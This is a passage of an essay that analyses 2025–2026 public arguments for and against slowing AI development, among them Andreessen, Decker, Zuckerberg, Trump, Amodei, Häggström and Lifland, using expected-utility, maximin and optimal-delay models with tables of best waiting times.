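### Counting the deaths from delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early case for speed in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he attacked the precautionary principle.

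Adding up lives in this way is an expected-utility calculation, so it must also include the deaths from a failed launch. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay loses at most about 62 million lives. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk adds 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves lives in expectation if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Anyone who cites only the 62 million is assuming that the delay would lower the risk by less than that.

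In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker would accept a substantial risk of extinction if the only alternative were to stop AI for good. He writes that "extinction is not something special" because it only changes the timing of deaths that were coming anyway. He thinks it more responsible to care about the preferences of people now alive, so his rule is roughly to maximize expected utility on the person-affecting view. Under that rule, he can reasonably prefer a risky launch to none, but he doesn't consider a later, safer launch, which would often be better for the same people.

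The claim that extinction only rearranges deaths is also weaker than it sounds. If eight billion people with an average of 40 years left died tomorrow, they would lose 320 billion years of life. Curing a disease only rearranges deaths too, and Decker clearly thinks that is worth doing. He argues that being dead does not matter at all to the dead. If that makes extinction less bad, it also makes the deaths during a delay less bad, and those deaths are his main reason for hurrying.

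Decker adds that anyone who thinks the number of people matters should support advanced AI because it would help humans spread across the galaxy. A commenter rightly replied that if we judge by the interests of living people, those future settlers count for as little as the people extinction would prevent from existing. If the settlers count, extinction is special because they would never exist, and the argument from *Astronomical Waste* supports a long wait.

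Decker believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, and Häggström believes they would refuse, but both views are untested guesses.

### Leaving safety to the market

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown on 15 September 2026. He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, which gives companies "a strong natural incentive" to align their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also pointed to legal liability (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

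This argument is compatible with expected utility and needs no special attitude to risk. It mainly assumes that whatever endangers the public also costs the company money. That is plausible for an agent that ignores instructions, because customers notice and leave, but much less plausible for a failure that nobody notices until it is too late to switch products.

A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most 1/80,000 of that, so a company that cared only about profit would give extinction far too little weight even if the courts worked perfectly.

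Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice". If he were right, there would be nothing to weigh, and the dispute would be entirely about facts. But according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Huang also said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it. Such a company has to choose between speed and safety, at least for a while.

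### Winning the race

President Trump gave a different reason for speed, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The same weekend, he said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", and that critics were raising things that "won't happen", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

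Weighing the good against the bad is a form of expected utility. If extinction can't happen, every rule in the running example, including maximin, favours a launch. The remark about winning uses different reasoning. It treats a Chinese lead as a total loss, regardless of how likely that is or how much of what Americans value would survive it. House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly called losing the race "a threat to every single American".

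Trump and Johnson therefore consider the worst case for slowing down but not for going ahead. Someone who used maximin consistently would also have to consider a launch that kills every American, and someone who used expected utility would put a probability on both disasters. How someone ranks the disasters matters more than how cautious they are in general. In the earlier racing example, a developer who considered a rival's victory as bad as extinction raced at the same odds whether or not it gave bad outcomes extra weight.

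Trump later acknowledged some danger from AI. In November he told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He still opposed any "globalist regulation", and that position would rule out some ways for the US and China to slow down together. However, his government has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

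The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described an American proposal for slower AI development as an attempt to curb China's AI (quoted in the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If each country thinks a joint slowdown is a way for the other to win, better evidence about the danger of extinction may not persuade them to agree to one.

### Near-certain doom and small risks

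Yudkowsky and Soares can justify a ban without risk aversion, because they think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk is 99 percent, launching has higher expected utility than never launching only if success makes life more than 100 times as good, and Bostrom puts it at 35 times as good.

Their disagreement with Bostrom about timing is also largely about facts. Under his formula, the best wait for people now alive is about 16 years if the starting risk is 99 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the best wait is eight months. If safety work achieved nothing, the best wait would always be zero, and someone who expected safety work to fail in this way would have to rely on the comparison with never launching.

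The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The safety condition works like a cap on risk, though the letter gives no number. The other condition requires the public's consent, so it would block a launch that lacked strong public support even if every expert considered it safe.

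Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reason: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Almost everyone could agree to that as worded, because it assumes the loss of control. It is harder to establish that every superintelligence would be uncontrollable, including one built after fifty years of safety research. Under expected utility, a permanent ban makes sense only if the risk will always stay above the break-even level. A ban also leaves humanity exposed to other catastrophes that a safe superintelligence could have prevented, and advocates who reason from worst cases have to count those too.

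Some opponents of AI consider even a small risk of extinction intolerable. Ordinary caution doesn't lead to that view if the benefit is large. Under Buchak's rule with r(x) = x^k, refusing a 1 percent risk of extinction when success would make life twice as good requires a k of about 69. The most cautious attitude she considers reasonable corresponds to a k of about 2.6.

A vast future is a reason to wait for a lower risk but not to refuse for ever, and maximin forbids a launch only if never launching is perfectly safe. The remaining argument is that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives without their permission, as in Häggström's taxi driver case. Decker answers that we endanger others whenever we drive to work or talk to someone while carrying flu. He is right that a ban on imposing any risk would be absurd, but those risks are tiny compared with 1 percent, and people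 accept them from one another as part of ordinary life.

Advocates of delay can also switch between arguments about existing people and arguments about future people. Häggström has called future generations an impractical detour in arguments about AI, yet he objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his concern for them. Ignoring future generations makes little difference to someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, but at lower risks it can shorten the optimal delay by decades.

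### Does "an extra year or two" follow?

Other people in the industry want to slow down without stopping. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Inc. Russia, its 1,178 signatories included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow advanced AI if that became necessary. Because they were asking for an option, even someone who would not slow down today could sign. Under expected utility, such an option is worth having if its drawbacks are small enough and there is some chance of needing it.

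In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He had opposed a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now considers models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This change of mind fits the timing models, in which waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing. Amodei also says that companies use only 5 to 10 percent of the value of existing AI. Less would therefore be lost in a slowdown, since people could keep finding uses for the systems they already have.

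Suppose the risk is 25 percent, the top of the range that heads of AI companies have mentioned. At the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, a two-year wait is better for people now alive than an immediate launch if it lowers the risk to below about 21 percent. If we also count a long future, a much smaller reduction is enough to justify the wait. Amodei's proposal therefore easily meets both standards if two years would greatly reduce the risk.

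It is harder to say whether to stop waiting after two years. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, but Bostrom's basic model uses a rate of 2.5 percent, so a short delay is less harmful than his model implies. The table shows the best length of wait at both death rates, given a starting risk of 25 percent. The last column is for someone who cares only about humanity's survival and estimates the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1 percent a year.

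| Risk that safety work removes each year | Risk after two years | Best wait, 2.5% die a year | Best wait, 0.8% die a year | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.8 years | 13 years | 31 years |
| 50% | 6% | 2.9 years | 4.6 years | 7.4 years |
| 90% | 0.25% | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |

At the actual death rate, a wait of about two years is best only if safety work removes around 90 percent of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 10 percent, the best wait for people now alive is about 13 years, or somewhat less because their death rate will rise as they age. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes hardly changes these figures. Under minimax regret, two years is acceptable, but so are far longer waits, and maximin doesn't distinguish between them. "An extra year or two" is therefore a reasonable minimum under several rules, but recommending it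 as the full length of the wait assumes very fast safety research.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disputes this premise. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping the researchers. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk of extinction, so the evidence can't yet settle the matter.

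### What the companies have offered

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported Amodei, though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed his whole plan. Altman said pacing didn't mean stopping. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". How much this restricts OpenAI depends on how much risk counts as reckless, even though it sounds like an absolute limit.

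David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack, but their motives don't affect whether a slowdown would make AI safer. His remark about permission is fair for steps that help even if no other company takes them, but a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival overtake it.

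Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said they would rather never create a superintelligence than create one in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) rightly reports this as a call for caution, but the statement only ranks two outcomes and doesn't give the chance of failure they would accept. Even a person willing to accept a 97 percent risk agrees that never launching is better than a launch that fails.

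They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, which amounts to a limit on risk. And they want to limit how far AI surpasses people, because people could still lack control of a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Even a successful launch might then count as a loss, which would lower the success ratio G.

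In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that developers can make the risk "very small" with the right choices. This is a good objection to any model that compares only launching now with never launching. But a developer who can lower the risk still has to decide when it is low enough, and "very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

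Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is evidence that extra time can be productive, though the number of fixes is weak evidence of how much the risk of extinction fell.

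Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14 days for each of six generations of models adds up to only 84 days. At Bostrom's death rate, an 84-day wait would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut a 25 percent risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Häggström doesn't deny that 84 days are better than nothing, but he objects that Anthropic could abandon the project instead.

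Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. In this comparison, driving slowly doesn't help the driver see the edge. Amodei thinks slower development would help researchers see the danger, because they learn about it by studying new models. If Häggström is right that it wouldn't, slowing down only postpones the catastrophe.

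### If the other side won't stop

The table below sets out the main positions. The rules are inferred from what people have said, and most of those people have never named a rule.

| Speaker | Claim | Implied rule | Key premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Slowing AI costs lives | Expected utility for people now alive | Delay does little to lower extinction risk |
| Decker | A substantial risk is better than stopping AI | Expected utility for people now alive | Only advanced AI can prevent death |
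| Zuckerberg | The industry needs no joint slowdown | Expected utility, with companies judging the risk | Customers and courts punish dangerous AI in time |
| Trump | Whoever wins AI, wins | Worst case for losing, expected utility for launching | AI's dangers are minor and a Chinese lead is disastrous |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Ban superintelligence | Expected utility | Extinction is almost certain |
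| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Prohibit it until experts and the public agree | A cap on risk, plus consent | Experts can establish safety in advance |
| Casar | Ban it permanently | A limit that no benefit can outweigh | Superintelligence will never be controllable |
| Amodei | Slow down, but don't stop | Expected utility with a risk that people can lower | A year or two of safety work achieves a great deal |
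| Lifland | Pause and negotiate with China | A very low cap on risk, except in an unavoidable race | Safety needs many years |
| Häggström | Stop, whatever rivals do | A duty not to endanger everyone | Stopping delays the catastrophe or prevents it |

Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so. In the earlier racing example, a company that held back raised the total risk of extinction from 30 to 35 percent if its rival was reckless enough. In that case, his principle would favour staying in the race if it is about the outcome, but the company should still stop if the principle is about what a company itself may do. On the second reading, his dispute with Amodei is about ethics as well as facts. Häggström also wants companies that stop to raise public awareness, which might persuade others to stop too and so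 lower the total risk.

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. He would accept more risk of extinction to avoid a Chinese victory, so he can't consider every such risk intolerable.

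Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely. But if Anthropic stopped while China continued, an authoritarian state might well build it first. If nobody could build it safely, he could keep both commitments, because a rival would not win by launching it. If only Anthropic's own methods were unsafe, he would have to choose between stopping and trying to keep an authoritarian state from building it first.

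In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone who matters. If Amodei would, his objection to a pause is mainly that rivals would break it, and better ways to check on them could change his mind. If he wouldn't, he must think the benefits of continuing are worth the remaining risk, and he would have to say how large that risk is.
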